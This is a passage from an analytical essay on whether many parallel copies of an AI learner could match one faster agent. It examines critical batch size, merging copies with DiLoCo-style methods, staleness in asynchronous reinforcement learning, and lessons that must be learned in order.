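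| Task | Unit | Critical batch size early in training | Average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | images | 20 | 200 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | images | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Text (Billion Word) | tokens | 700 | 100,000 |
| Atari games | frames | 100 to 1,000 | 400 to 8,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one | frames | 50,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Dota 2, five against five | frames | not measured | over 8,000,000 (estimate) |

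The limit varies enormously with the task. A thousand copies that each supply one image would replace a 170-fold speedup on the digits and a 940-fold speedup on ImageNet. The figure for the full game of Dota is weaker evidence because McCandlish and colleagues found it impractical to vary the batch size there. They instead took the batch size that OpenAI's Dota team had chosen and treated it as a lower bound.

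They expected harder tasks to have higher limits, because the examples in a hard task have less in common and their gradients point in less similar directions. The limit rises during training for the same reason. At first, the model learns the same easy lessons from almost any example. Later, the true gradient shrinks while the noise stays about the same, so the program needs more examples to find the gradient's direction.

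The derivation also considers only the next step, and the step that lowers the loss most now may not be best in the long run. Some researchers had reported that large batches produce models that do well on their training data but worse on new data. Christopher Shallue and colleagues examined many combinations of models and data at about the same time, and McCandlish and colleagues cite them as finding no such gap with properly tuned settings. Shallue and colleagues described three regimes. Doubling a small batch halves the number of steps, further increases save less, and eventually a larger batch saves no steps.

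### Language models and the amount of data

The models in those experiments were small. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues later trained language models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters at different batch sizes and counted the steps each needed to reach a target loss. As Schaipp recounts in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026), the critical batch size changed little with model size when the amount of training text stayed the same, but changed a lot with the amount of text. It grew roughly as the amount of text to the power 0.47, slightly more slowly than the square root.

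This matters if a human-level model needs far more than one lifetime of experience, as Cotra feared. A thousand times as much data raises the critical batch size about 26-fold, so a run at that batch size needs about 39 times as many steps. Suppose a thousand copies just reach the critical batch size for one lifetime of data and finish the run in 11 days. With a thousand lifetimes of data, developers could use 26,000 copies just as efficiently, but the run would take 14 months. They could use up to a million copies, but most of the extra computation would be wasted. No number of GPUs would then shorten the run to Cannell's month unless each step became faster.

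In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size at different points in the training of OLMo, a language model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They used the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. From each intermediate version, they restarted training at several batch sizes, increased the step size with the square root of the batch size, and trained on 2 billion more tokens. They then looked for the largest batch size whose final loss was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch size.

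For both models, the critical batch size began near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. It was near zero only in relative terms, since the smallest batch Merrill and colleagues tried at the very start was 64 documents, about 260,000 tokens. The gradient noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude and, for the larger model, did not even follow the same trend. This casts doubt on using the noise scale as a shortcut, which GPT-3's developers had mentioned in their report. It doesn't cast the same doubt on the critical batch size, which Merrill and colleagues measured directly.

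They also tested whether developers could exploit the rise. One run kept a batch of 1,024 documents throughout. A second began with 1,024, doubled to 2,048 after 168 billion tokens and doubled again to 4,096 after 503 billion. A third used 4,096 from the start. All three trained the smaller model on 608 billion tokens and then on another 50 billion while the step size fell to zero.

The run with the gradual increase took 43% fewer steps than the small-batch run and finished with a slightly lower loss, 2.543 against 2.549. The run with large batches throughout took 75% fewer steps and finished at 2.551. Its loss was 0.002 higher than the small-batch run's, a fifth of what Merrill and colleagues treat as noise in their own measurements. On a set of question-answering tests, the small-batch run did best and the large-batch run was about 2% worse, but with only one run of each kind, this may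 be due to chance. Even so, four times as many copies replaced nearly a fourfold speedup.

If the critical batch size stops growing at 17 million tokens, each further lifetime of text adds the same number of steps, and training on a thousand times as much data could take close to a thousand times as long. Merrill and colleagues think the average critical batch size over a run should still rise with the amount of data, but they are unsure whether their curve fits the square-root law.

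### When small batches waste data too

In the formula from McCandlish and colleagues, smaller batches always use data better, so a batch of one example uses it best. This gives the fast agent its advantage, because it can update after every example. Schaipp points out that this does not hold for language models trained with AdamW, a widely used optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). With a fixed amount of text, batches can be too small as well as too large. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also distinguishes the critical batch size, which concerns time and computation, from the optimal batch size, which gives the best final model.

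Schaipp proposes a formula that covers both:

loss = L₀ + a₁/Nᵅ + a₂/Mᵝ + a₃/Kᵞ

Here N is the number of parameters, M the number of tokens in a batch and K the number of steps. The other symbols are constants that he fitted to 246 results from an earlier collection of about 3,000 training runs. More copies increase M and so reduce the third term, but only more steps can reduce the last one. For a fixed total of D tokens, a larger batch leaves fewer steps, and the batch size that balances the two terms to give the lowest loss is about 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens.

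By Cotra's figures, a lifetime of unbroken reading is 4 billion words. If the formula holds for so little text, and a word counts as one token, the best batch size is about 180,000 tokens, which divides the lifetime's reading into about 22,000 training steps. A thousand copies reading at human speed would collect a batch every 45 seconds and finish in 11 days. One agent running a thousand times faster would also do best to wait for 180,000 tokens before each update, so it would take just as long and gain nothing from being able to update more often.

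The fast agent might even do worse than the copies if it read its books in order, since each update would be based on a couple of novels instead of a thousand passages by different authors. It could avoid this by switching between many books, as the copies do.

The formula has known weaknesses. Schaipp's fit puts L₀ at about zero, which would mean a large enough model could predict text perfectly. The fit also predicts the best batch size much more accurately than the loss at other batch sizes. Using a separate curve, he found that the largest batch that wastes no more than 5% of the computation is about four times the size of the smallest.

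Schaipp compares his estimate of the exponent with others that range from 0.383 to 0.688. With a thousand times as much data, the best batch size would grow 14-fold at the lowest of these exponents and 116-fold at the highest, and the number of steps would grow 71-fold and 9-fold respectively. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 39-fold is in the middle of the range for batch size, although it concerns the critical batch size.

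The critical batch size can also depend on how performance is measured. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) trained models to predict what users of an online service would do next, with batches of 64 to 2,048. The critical batch size was about 570 for the loss, but only about a third of that for ranking measures, which reward putting the right answer near the top of a list. Almost every measurement of critical batch size in language models uses the loss. If the abilities that people care about behave like the ranking measures, the published limits somewhat overstate how many copies are useful.

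### Whether newer optimizers raise the limit

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, so an optimizer raises it by reducing S_min, the number of steps needed with perfect gradients, by a larger factor than E_min, the minimum number of examples. Some optimizers can probably do this. When the loss curves steeply in one direction and gently in another, a plain gradient step must be short enough for the steep direction, which makes progress slow in the gentle one. More copies can't fix this, because the gradient is already accurate. An optimizer that accounts for curvature can take longer steps in the gentle direction. McCandlish and colleagues suggested in 2018 that such methods might make larger batches more useful.

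Muon, an optimizer from 2024, evens out the size of the update across directions within each network layer. Schaipp cites work from Essential AI as showing that Muon allows larger batches than AdamW, but he leaves open how it would change his formula. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) also reports a high limit on batch size with another recent method. For a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens, raising the batch from 256,000 to 2 million tokens changed the best achievable loss by no more than 0.004. Schaipp's formula, fitted to AdamW runs, gives a best batch of about 310,000 tokens for that much text. The two sets of runs differ in more than the optimizer, so this comparison is only suggestive.

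A better optimizer would matter most where copies replace the least serial speed. Doubling r from 10 to 20 nearly doubles the speedup that a thousand copies can replace, from 11-fold to 21-fold. Doubling r from 1,000 to 2,000 raises that speedup from 500-fold to 667-fold, which would shorten a 22-day run by about five days.

### The argument from harder tasks

In a discussion under Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, one commenter argued that the speed of a single instance hardly matters. The commenter's example was AlphaZero, which trained in a few hours because hundreds or thousands of instances played at perhaps 0.05 seconds per move. More complicated sets of tasks have larger noise scales, and a general AI would train on text, video, photographs and many games, so the commenter thought it could use as much parallel hardware as was available.

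The reasoning holds for unrelated tasks. Suppose we train one model on k such tasks in equal shares, and all the tasks have gradients of the same length and equally noisy examples. Averaging shrinks each task's gradient to 1/k of its length. Because the k gradients point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add, so the squared length of the average gradient is k × 1/k², or 1/k of the value for a single task. The noise from one example doesn't shrink, so the noise scale rises about k-fold.

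Training on k unrelated tasks need not take more steps than training on one. The averaged loss is k times flatter along each task's own directions, so the program can take steps k times as long, and each step advances every task as much as training on that task alone would. A thousand unrelated tasks would take a thousand times as much experience as one, but copies could gather all of it in parallel.

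The more the tasks overlap, the smaller the benefit. If all k tasks are the same, the noise scale doesn't change. A person's skills overlap a great deal, and a general learner depends on this overlap because it lets practice at one thing improve another. So a lifetime of varied experience should raise the limit by a factor smaller than the number of tasks it includes.

The comparison between games fits the commenter's argument. Dota's noise scale was roughly a thousand times Atari's, but according to McCandlish and colleagues the number of training steps did not differ by as much. They suggested that perhaps much of the extra computation for more powerful models could run in parallel. The results for language models are less favourable, because the limit grows more slowly than the data, and in OLMo it levelled off. The commenter's "How much ya got?" is therefore too optimistic for a developer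 with a million copies, although a thousand copies would usually be well within the limit.

The commenter also argued from full-batch training, in which every step uses the entire data set, so the gradient has no sampling noise. In a 2021 paper, Geiping and colleagues trained an image-recognition network in 3,000 full-batch steps, while ordinary training with small batches took 117,000. The commenter reasoned that, with nearly unlimited computation, the training could finish 39 times sooner.

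Large batches saved many steps for that network, but even an unlimited number of copies could replace only a 39-fold speedup, so a thirty-year run would still take nine months. The full batch would also use more computation. If the small batches held 128 images and the data set 50,000, which are common sizes for such experiments, the full batch was 390 times as large and the total computation ten times as great. Recognizing small images is an easy task with a low critical batch size, so the example is weak evidence about learning from a whole lifetime of experience. If anything, it illustrates what happens when r is small.

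### A learner that needs only one lifetime

Another commenter in the same discussion raised the harder problem that the brain seems to learn quickly "at batch size 1, sidestepping all these gradient noise considerations". All the measurements above come from systems that need much more experience than the human-like learner assumed in Cannell's month.

If a human-like learner needs at least the 5 billion time steps of a lifetime, its critical batch size is by definition 5 billion divided by S_min, the number of updates it would need with perfect gradients. A thousand copies are then worth at least a 500-fold speedup only if S_min is no more than about 5 million.

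Today's language models need far fewer updates than that. The OLMo runs of Merrill and colleagues took about 157,000 steps with small batches and 89,000 with gradually larger ones. They used 658 billion tokens, about 165 lifetimes of unbroken reading. If a better algorithm reached the same result in the same number of steps with one lifetime of text, the critical batch size would fall 165-fold, from 17 million tokens to about 100,000. A thousand copies could just fill that batch by each contributing a 100-token passage to every step, and they would be equivalent to a 500-fold speedup.

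But a human-like learner might instead be efficient because it updates often, with each update changing what it can learn from the next moment. In the extreme case, it would need nearly all 5 billion updates in order, r would be about one, and a thousand copies would only double the training speed. The brain provides no direct evidence either way. According to a reply in the discussion, animals cannot split into copies and merge again, so evolution could not have used parallel learning even if the brain's algorithm allows it.

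## Merging what separate copies have learned

If a thousand copies learn different things, developers still have to combine what they learned in one model. In the discussion under his post on the lifetime anchor, Byrnes asked whether this would work for a brain-like learner. He imagined ten identical copies of a model akin to an eight-year-old's brain. For an hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a television show about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and the rest do other things. He asked whether developers could then merge the ten into one model that has all the new memories and skills, and is no worse than if it had done the ten things in turn.

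Byrnes expected machine-learning engineers to say that copies could merge what they had learned, because engineers have pooled learning across machines for years. He gave this limited weight, since his post assumes that the brain's learning algorithm is very different from theirs. He imagined a biologist saying that copies could not merge, because brains did not evolve to do so and there is no reason to expect they could. This biologist thinks of intelligence as a contraption of interdependent parts that would break if anyone changed how its basic steps work. Byrnes disagrees with that view, but his post used the biologist's conclusion as a worst case.

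A commenter replied that the biologist's answer assumes its conclusion, since animals never had the chance to split and merge. Some algorithms for animal-level intelligence may allow merging and others may not, but the commenter saw no evidence that animals have the kind that doesn't, or that this kind works better. The commenter also argued that copies would be useful even if nobody could combine their gradients. A person about to enter a maze of swinging blades would be glad to watch others run through it first, and an agent could likewise study its copies' records before acting again.

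Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would help, but he didn't know how much. It might cut thirty years of experience time to fifteen, or five, or two. He was cautiously optimistic about copies that study different enough subjects and merge often, though he thought some lessons have to be learned in order. Since brains provide no evidence either way, the only measurements come from existing neural networks.

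### Four ways to merge

Copies can average their gradients at every step. If Byrnes's ten copies did so after each time step of 200 milliseconds, they would share one set of parameters throughout the hour, so their parameters would not need merging at the end. They would make 18,000 updates, each based on ten experiences, while a single model doing the ten things in turn could make 180,000. How much this difference matters depends on the critical batch size. Averaging also requires constant communication, and it leaves out anything a copy holds outside its parameters, such as its plan for the next tower of the sandcastle.

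The copies can instead send recordings of everything they experience to one central learner. This keeps the most information, because the learner can mix the recordings in any order and return to them later. The truck book and the baking show are the same whichever version of the model sees them, but what happened with the sandcastle depended on the copy's actions, and therefore on its parameters at the time. If the learner's parameters have changed since then, the recording shows the behaviour of an outdated model, a problem called staleness. The learner must also process ten hours of experience in one hour. Unless it is ten times faster than the copies, developers have to divide its work among machines, which means averaging gradients again.

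In local stochastic gradient descent (local SGD), a variant of the ordinary training method, each copy updates its own parameters for many steps. A central program then averages the changes and sends the result to every copy. If the copies merge every H steps instead of after every step, they communicate H times less often. But their parameters drift apart between merges, and each copy computes gradients at its own parameters, so the average may differ from what any single learner would have reached.

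Developers can also let each copy finish training and average the parameters once. This needs the least communication, but there is no later training to repair a bad merge.

### Why averaging two good networks can give a bad one

Consider a network with one input x, two internal units and two parameters:

output = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x)

The network should output the size of x without its sign, such as 3 for both 3 and −3. The parameters (1, −1) do this perfectly, with one unit handling positive numbers and the other handling negative ones. The parameters (−1, 1) work equally well, with the units' roles swapped. Their average is (0, 0), which outputs zero for every input. Larger networks have many more equivalent arrangements, because reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output.

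Averaging gradients avoids this because the copies always share the same parameters, so each unit plays the same role in every copy. Suppose two copies start at (0.5, −0.5), and the loss is half the squared error. One copy gets x = 1 and computes the gradient (−0.5, 0). The other gets x = −1 and computes (0, 0.5). The average is (−0.25, 0.25), and a step of size one moves both copies to (0.75, −0.75). The next step moves them to (0.875, −0.875), and each step halves the remaining error.

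Cannell's copies also start identical, so swapped jobs are a danger only if the copies train apart long enough to reorganize themselves differently. A more immediate problem is that averaging dilutes what each copy learned. Suppose two copies start at (0.5, −0.5) and train separately until they stop improving, one on positive numbers and the other on negative ones. They finish at (1, −0.5) and (0.5, −1), which average to (0.75, −0.75), so the merged model keeps only half of what each copy learned.

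When ten copies each learn something unique, a plain average keeps a tenth of each lesson. If every copy relearns its lesson fully before the next merge, the missing part shrinks by 10% per merge, and it takes 22 merges to retain 90% of each lesson. With a thousand copies, it takes about 2,300 merges.

Adding the changes instead of averaging them would give (1, −1), the perfect solution. But if both copies had trained on positive numbers, adding their changes would move w₁ from 0.5 to 1.5, as far above the target as it started below. The best size for the merged step therefore depends on how much of what the copies learned overlaps.

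### Experiments with copies that train apart

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, makes the size of the merged step adjustable. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, treat the average change over H steps as if it were a gradient and pass it to a second optimizer, which keeps some momentum from previous merges. If θ is the shared starting point and θᵢ is where copy i ends up, the average change is:

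Δ = (1/k) · [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)]

Merging after every step (H = 1) with the simplest optimizers is the same as averaging gradients, and merging only once, at the end, is the same as averaging finished models. In tests, plain averaging of the copies' changes performed poorly compared with averaging with momentum.

The main experiment comes close to addressing Byrnes's question, because it includes a model that did the same amount of training in series. Douillard and colleagues trained a language model with 150 million parameters for 24,000 steps, then continued training it in several different ways for another 64,000 steps. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

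| Training after the shared start | Wall-clock time | Computation and text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| 8 times the batch size, gradients averaged at every step | 1 | 8 | 15.30 |
| 8 copies, merged every 500 steps | 1 | 8 | 15.02 |
| One copy, 8 times as many steps | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

An agent running eight times faster could finish the last run in the time the copies took. The merged copies got 80% of that run's improvement over the single copy, and gradient averaging got 62%. So the answer to Byrnes's question was no in this case, though the difference was small. The comparison may be unfair to gradient averaging, since the team tuned DiLoCo's second optimizer but left the ordinary optimizer's settings unchanged. A fast agent could also use the second optimizer, which helped even with one copy.

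The eight copies read about different subjects because the team had clustered the text by topic. When the team divided it at random instead, the perplexity was 15.08, so separate subjects did no harm. This supports Byrnes's hope that what one copy learns about trucks would merge well with what another learns about baking.

Adding more copies helped much less. Sixteen reached 14.91 and sixty-four reached 14.96, both still worse than the single copy that took eight times as many steps on an eighth of the sixty-four copies' text. In this experiment, sixty-four copies could not replace even an eightfold speedup. But each copy was already using batches of 524,000 tokens, so the combined batch for sixty-four copies may have been far beyond the critical batch size. Copies that each processed only a little text per step could do better.

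Merging less often raised perplexity only slightly. Perplexity was 2.9% higher with 1,000 steps between merges than with 50. Making each copy miss half its merges at random raised perplexity by 2.1%.

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested whether the method works for larger models. They trained with each method on the same total amount of text and merged the copies every 30 steps. The table shows how much the final loss differed from that of ordinary gradient averaging.

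| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, although for four copies it stopped shrinking at 2.4 billion parameters. For the two largest models, the team predicted the best settings instead of searching for them. At 10 billion parameters, two copies and one copy with the second optimizer both beat ordinary training by exactly the same amount. The advantage therefore comes from the optimizer, and splitting the work between two copies did not measurably worsen the result.

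The best size for the merged step rose with the number of copies, as expected from the dilution example. It also rose with the time between merges, which surprised the team because copies that have drifted further apart might seem to need a smaller step.

Charles and colleagues fitted a formula in which the loss is proportional to the number of copies to the power 0.0116. It predicts that a thousand copies would have a loss about 8% higher than one copy, which a single-copy model less than half the size could match. This is a large extrapolation, since they tested at most eight copies, and the formula ignores the fact that the penalty for adding copies shrinks as models get larger. If the formula is roughly right, merging a thousand copies would give a considerably worse model than training a single copy, but still a useful one.

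### Does a similar loss mean a similar model?

A merged model might predict text well but still be worse in ways the loss doesn't show. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, using nanochat, a small open-source project that covers every stage of building a chatbot. They trained a model of about 550 million parameters with eight copies, merging every 100 steps, and then trained it on dialogue and worked examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the merged model scored 24.7%, about what random guessing among four options would give, while the ordinary model scored 33.0%. Switching back to gradient averaging after the first stage did not help; that model scored 24.5%.

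Acker and colleagues suggest that the copies had developed incompatible internal representations, and that averaging them caused irreparable damage. But even before the later stages, their merged model's loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the ordinary model's. Charles and colleagues had found a gap of only 0.045 for eight copies of a model that size, though they merged more often. Poor settings could explain much of the damage.

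Larger experiments at Google gave better results. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the copies don't all have to merge at once. Eight groups of chips each train a copy, and a central program merges one twenty-fourth of the model at a time, using whichever copies are ready. A model with 5 billion parameters trained this way on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. Results were also similar at 9 billion parameters. The team reports that later training stages work normally, which they did not with nanochat.

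In another test, Decoupled DiLoCo started with four copies and at times added twelve more, so that sixteen copies did half of the computation. Ideally, this would cut the training time to 62.5% of what four copies alone would need. It took 62%, and the test scores hardly changed. At least between four and sixteen copies, adding copies worked almost as well as speeding up each one.

The timing of merges still mattered. When the copies ran at different speeds and the central program merged as soon as any copy was ready, it usually merged one at a time. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the average image score fell to 25.7, from 37.6 when the program waited for all eight copies. Waiting briefly so that several copies could report brought the score back to 37.0.

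Developers can also merge the copies just once, at the end of training. Douillard and colleagues describe work by Mitchell Wortsman and others, who started from one pretrained model, trained several versions on different tasks or with different settings, and averaged the results. This often works because models with a common origin tend to have no loss barrier between them, meaning that the loss stays low all along the straight line from one set of parameters to the other. In the small example, the line from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) has a barrier at (0, 0). Researchers have since merged finished models in language processing and in training from human feedback. Such merges combine models that did most of their learning before they were separated, whereas Cannell's copies would have to do nearly all of theirs separately. Douillard and colleagues consider a single merge at the end of training suboptimal.

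### Staleness

A copy that acts in the world, as in the sandcastle example, creates its own training data, and so does a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Copies of the model attempt mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and a learner makes the successful behaviour more likely. Some attempts take much longer than others. If the learner waits for all of them, many chips sit idle, so asynchronous systems let it keep updating the model while copies with older parameters finish their attempts.

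The learner then trains on choices it might no longer make. It can correct for this by weighting each choice by its probability under the current parameters divided by its probability under the old ones. If the old version made a choice half the time and the new one makes it a tenth of the time, the weight is 0.2. But a choice that has gone from 1% to 50% gets a weight of 50, and a few weights of that size can dominate an update. Training programs therefore usually limit the weights, which makes training steadier but the correction somewhat less accurate.

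In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) measure staleness by the number of updates the learner has made since a copy produced its data. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with different limits on this lag. Higher limits slowed early learning, and a limit of eight updates slowed it most. Part of the lag builds up while a copy works on a problem, and the rest, which is avoidable, builds up while the finished attempt waits in a queue. The team discarded surplus attempts when the queue was too long, and matched the accuracy of training without staleness while using 47% less GPU time.

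Staleness can also make training collapse. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, without any special correction for old data. The largest step size at which training stayed stable was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes of the copies' parameters. If copies refresh every hundred updates instead of every ten, the learner must take steps about a tenth as large. It then moves about as far between refreshes as before, so the extra updates help little. A smaller step size may also only postpone the collapse, so an unstable run can look stable for a long time.

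This suggests that how far a learner has moved from the version its copies are using matters more than how many updates it has made. Once it has moved too far, it needs fresh experience. A single fast agent doesn't have this limit, because it can always act on its latest parameters.

With better corrections, models can learn from much older data. Using the method in *GAC* (2026), Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning tests after training on data 16 updates old, compared with 53.8% with fresh data. Other methods designed for old data scored four to five points lower. At 32 updates, uncorrected GRPO collapsed, while the GAC method remained stable. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) also concludes that models can learn from data far older than the usual limits allow if the training program handles the resulting instability. *Stale but Stable* (2026), which tested lags of one and eight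 updates, attributes some of the instability to applying the same limit to fresh and old data.

Some apparent harm from staleness comes from differences in problem difficulty. Hard problems take longer, so attempts at them are more likely to be out of date when they finish. In the asynchronous system described in *DORA* (2026), attempts from the current version succeeded 58.9% of the time and attempts one version old succeeded 55.6% of the time, but the gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. This comparison measures the quality of the attempts, not how much a learner gains from training on them.

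All of these lags are short compared with those in Cannell's scheme. If a thousand copies shared an update every 45 seconds, as in the earlier estimate for a lifetime of reading, an hour-long activity would span 80 updates and a day-long one would span 1,920. Copies could adopt new parameters partway through, but the early part of each recording would still come from an old version. Eighty small updates might do no more harm than eight large ones if the harm depends on how far the parameters move, but none of these experiments tested lags anywhere near 1,920 updates.

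### Memories and habits formed over weeks

Measured by how much they read, DiLoCo's copies were already separated for a long time. In 500 steps, each copy read about 260 million tokens, which would take a person two years of reading day and night. But the copies read unconnected passages of at most 1,024 tokens, and only the parameters carried over from one passage to the next. A copy running for eleven days would have a connected history, including people it had met and projects it had left unfinished.

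The usual tests would not show whether a merged model had kept such memories. Perplexity averages over a huge amount of text, so it would hardly change if the model forgot a conversation that only one copy had on its third day. Dilution is most severe for this kind of experience. In the calculation with 2,300 merges, each copy could keep relearning its lesson, but a conversation happens only once. Recordings would preserve it if the central learner trained on them often enough to remember it.

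Habits might conflict as well as fade. Suppose two copies learn to drive around a post, one passing it on the left and the other on the right, and a single parameter sets the steering angle. Averaging that parameter would produce a copy that drives straight into the post. One agent that met the post twice could repeat what had worked the first time.

Copies could also tell each other what they had learned, as people on a group project do. Byrnes doubted that this would speed up training much, since AI systems already have human textbooks and lectures. Sharing would be more useful for events that no textbook covers, but written notes convey facts much better than skills such as shaping wet sand.

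None of these experiments used the kind of system Byrnes had in mind, one that learns continually from a single connected stream of experience. With such a system, researchers could run his test directly by comparing the merged model with one that had gone through the ten hours one after another. They would ask both about trucks, baking and sandcastles, then repeat the test with copies kept separate for a day and then a week, instead of an hour.

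## Lessons that must come in order and tasks that take a fixed time

Trucks, baking and sandcastles are an easy test for merging because a learner can study them in any order. Byrnes's main doubt about copies concerned lessons that depend on one another. In the discussion under his post, he pointed out that people learn multiplication before exponentiation, and exponentiation before nonabelian cohomology, a topic in advanced algebra. A copy that starts with advanced algebra learns almost nothing from it. If another copy studies multiplication at the same time, merging the two produces a copy that knows multiplication but not advanced algebra.

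To the extent that learning works like this, experience doesn't simply add up across copies, though the first premise of Cannell's argument requires it to. It may also fail to add up when a task takes so long that the copies must act for weeks before any of them sees a result. Real robots and laboratories pose a related problem, because they run at a fixed pace however fast the learner thinks.

### How a chain of lessons sets the minimum time

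Byrnes hoped that copies could study different subjects and merge often, and that hope still applies here. While one copy practises multiplication, others can study French or cooking, and after the merge all of them are ready for exponentiation. But the copies in the DiLoCo experiments read about different subjects, so the results don't show how quickly copies can get through a single chain of lessons.

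Suppose a thirty-year education consists of ten lessons, each of which takes three years of experience and requires the one before. A thousand copies can all work on the first lesson, merge, and move on to the second together. If each lesson divides perfectly among them, they finish it in 1.1 days and all ten in 11 days, the same as the fast agent. Having to learn the lessons in order therefore doesn't slow the copies unless each lesson has a minimum duration that extra copies can't reduce, for instance because the model has to make a certain number of updates one after another.

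Let n be the number of lessons, E the experience each one needs, p the number of copies and m the minimum duration. In this simple case:

time for the chain = n × (the larger of E/p and m)

| Minimum duration of each lesson | Ten lessons, 1,000 copies | Ten lessons, a million copies | Speedup that 1,000 copies replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 days | 16 minutes | 1,000 |
| One day | 11 days | 10 days | 1,000 |
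| One week | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 160 |
| One month | 10 months | 10 months | 36 |
| One year | 10 years | 10 years | 3 |

If each lesson takes at least one week, about 160 copies finish the chain as fast as a thousand. The others could work on unrelated subjects, but the chain would still take ten weeks. If the minimum comes from the learner's own updates, a fast agent would do those a thousand times faster too, so its week would shrink to ten minutes. If the same thirty years were split into a hundred dependent lessons, even a one-day minimum per lesson would stretch the copies' training to 100 days.

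The minimum is hard to estimate from human schooling. A child takes many years to get from multiplication to advanced algebra, but copies could share the practice that a child has to do alone, and nobody knows how much of the time would remain. For a model that learns from text, the earlier estimate was about 22,000 updates for a lifetime of reading, or 2,200 for each lesson in a chain of ten. If no lesson needs more than that, the order of the lessons doesn't slow the copies.

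### Does the order of training matter in practice?

Developers usually shuffle the text they train language models on, so a model sees multiplication and advanced algebra in the same batch. It still learns easier things first and builds on them over successive training steps, so it learns little from the algebra passages it sees early. This matters little when text is plentiful, but it would matter more for a learner with only one lifetime of experience.

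Order mattered for the simulated robots that learned to cross rough ground in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021). The robots were copies of ANYmal, a four-legged machine, and all shared one set of parameters. Each started on easy terrain. A robot that walked off the edge of its square moved to a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the distance it should have went back a level. The steps grew from 5 to 20 centimetres high, and the slopes steepened to 25 degrees. Robots that finished the hardest level went to a random one, partly so that the model wouldn't forget the easier terrain.

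Rudin and colleagues found that training had to begin on easier ground. After 500 updates, the model could cross slopes and walk down stairs, but climbing stairs and getting over obstacles took longer. After 1,000 updates, robots had reached the top level on every kind of terrain. The full training took 1,500 updates and less than twenty minutes. The lessons had to come in order, but thousands of copies got through them quickly, and a robot on the stairs could use what others had learned on the slopes.

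*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a different experience. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five over ten months while the game, the network and the information it received kept changing, and carried the parameters over through more than twenty such changes. It then trained a second model, Rerun, from scratch using only the final setup. Rerun took two months and about 20% of the original's computation, and won over 98% of its games against the original.

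OpenAI Five had a longer and more varied training history than Rerun, which started fresh, yet it ended up weaker. Those changes came from the company's experiments and updates to the game, not from a planned course of lessons. Rerun also benefited from settings the team had worked out during the first ten months. A well-chosen order might still help, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that a long sequential history is valuable in itself.

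*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a different kind of dependence. A player that has learned to fight with ground units does worse if it starts building aircraft without knowing how to use them. Trial and error is very unlikely to produce the thousands of suitable actions needed before aircraft help it win. A thousand copies that all use aircraft badly mostly learn that aircraft lose games, and so would a single fast agent that explored in the same way.

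AlphaStar got around this by imitating human games before it learned from its own. In a smaller version of the experiment, agents with no human data reached a rating of 149, on a scale where a player that never acts scores zero. Imitation alone reached 936, and the full method, which also rewarded the agents for following human strategies, reached 1,540. These figures don't isolate the effect of order, because the agents without human data never saw any, even later in training, but they suggest that good examples can matter more than either copies or speed.

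### Tasks that take a month to judge

Suppose a model is learning to manage software projects, and each project takes a month to show whether it has succeeded. One copy working at human speed completes twelve projects a year. A thousand copies complete 12,000, but still in only twelve rounds, because all the copies in a round start before any of them finishes. An agent running a thousand times faster would need 43 minutes per project, if everything the project depends on kept up, and could change its approach after each one. None of Cannell's copies would finish their first project in the 11 days they need for a lifetime of experience.

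Developers could stagger the copies, starting a new one every 43 minutes. After the first month, results would arrive every 43 minutes, as they do for the fast agent. But each result would come from a project that began a month earlier, and any change the model made in response would take another month to test. The parameters could change many times a day, but a series of corrections, each building on the results of the previous one, could include only about twelve a year.

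Twelve rounds may be enough if the model only has to choose among known methods. In the slot-machine problem that Hillel and colleagues studied, a thousand players with twelve rounds of communication get a speedup of about 460, ignoring logarithmic factors, when they accept a machine whose average payout is within 0.01 of the best. A project is harder because its later stages depend on the earlier ones. If every copy makes a fatal mistake in the first week, the model learns nothing from that round about the fourth week.

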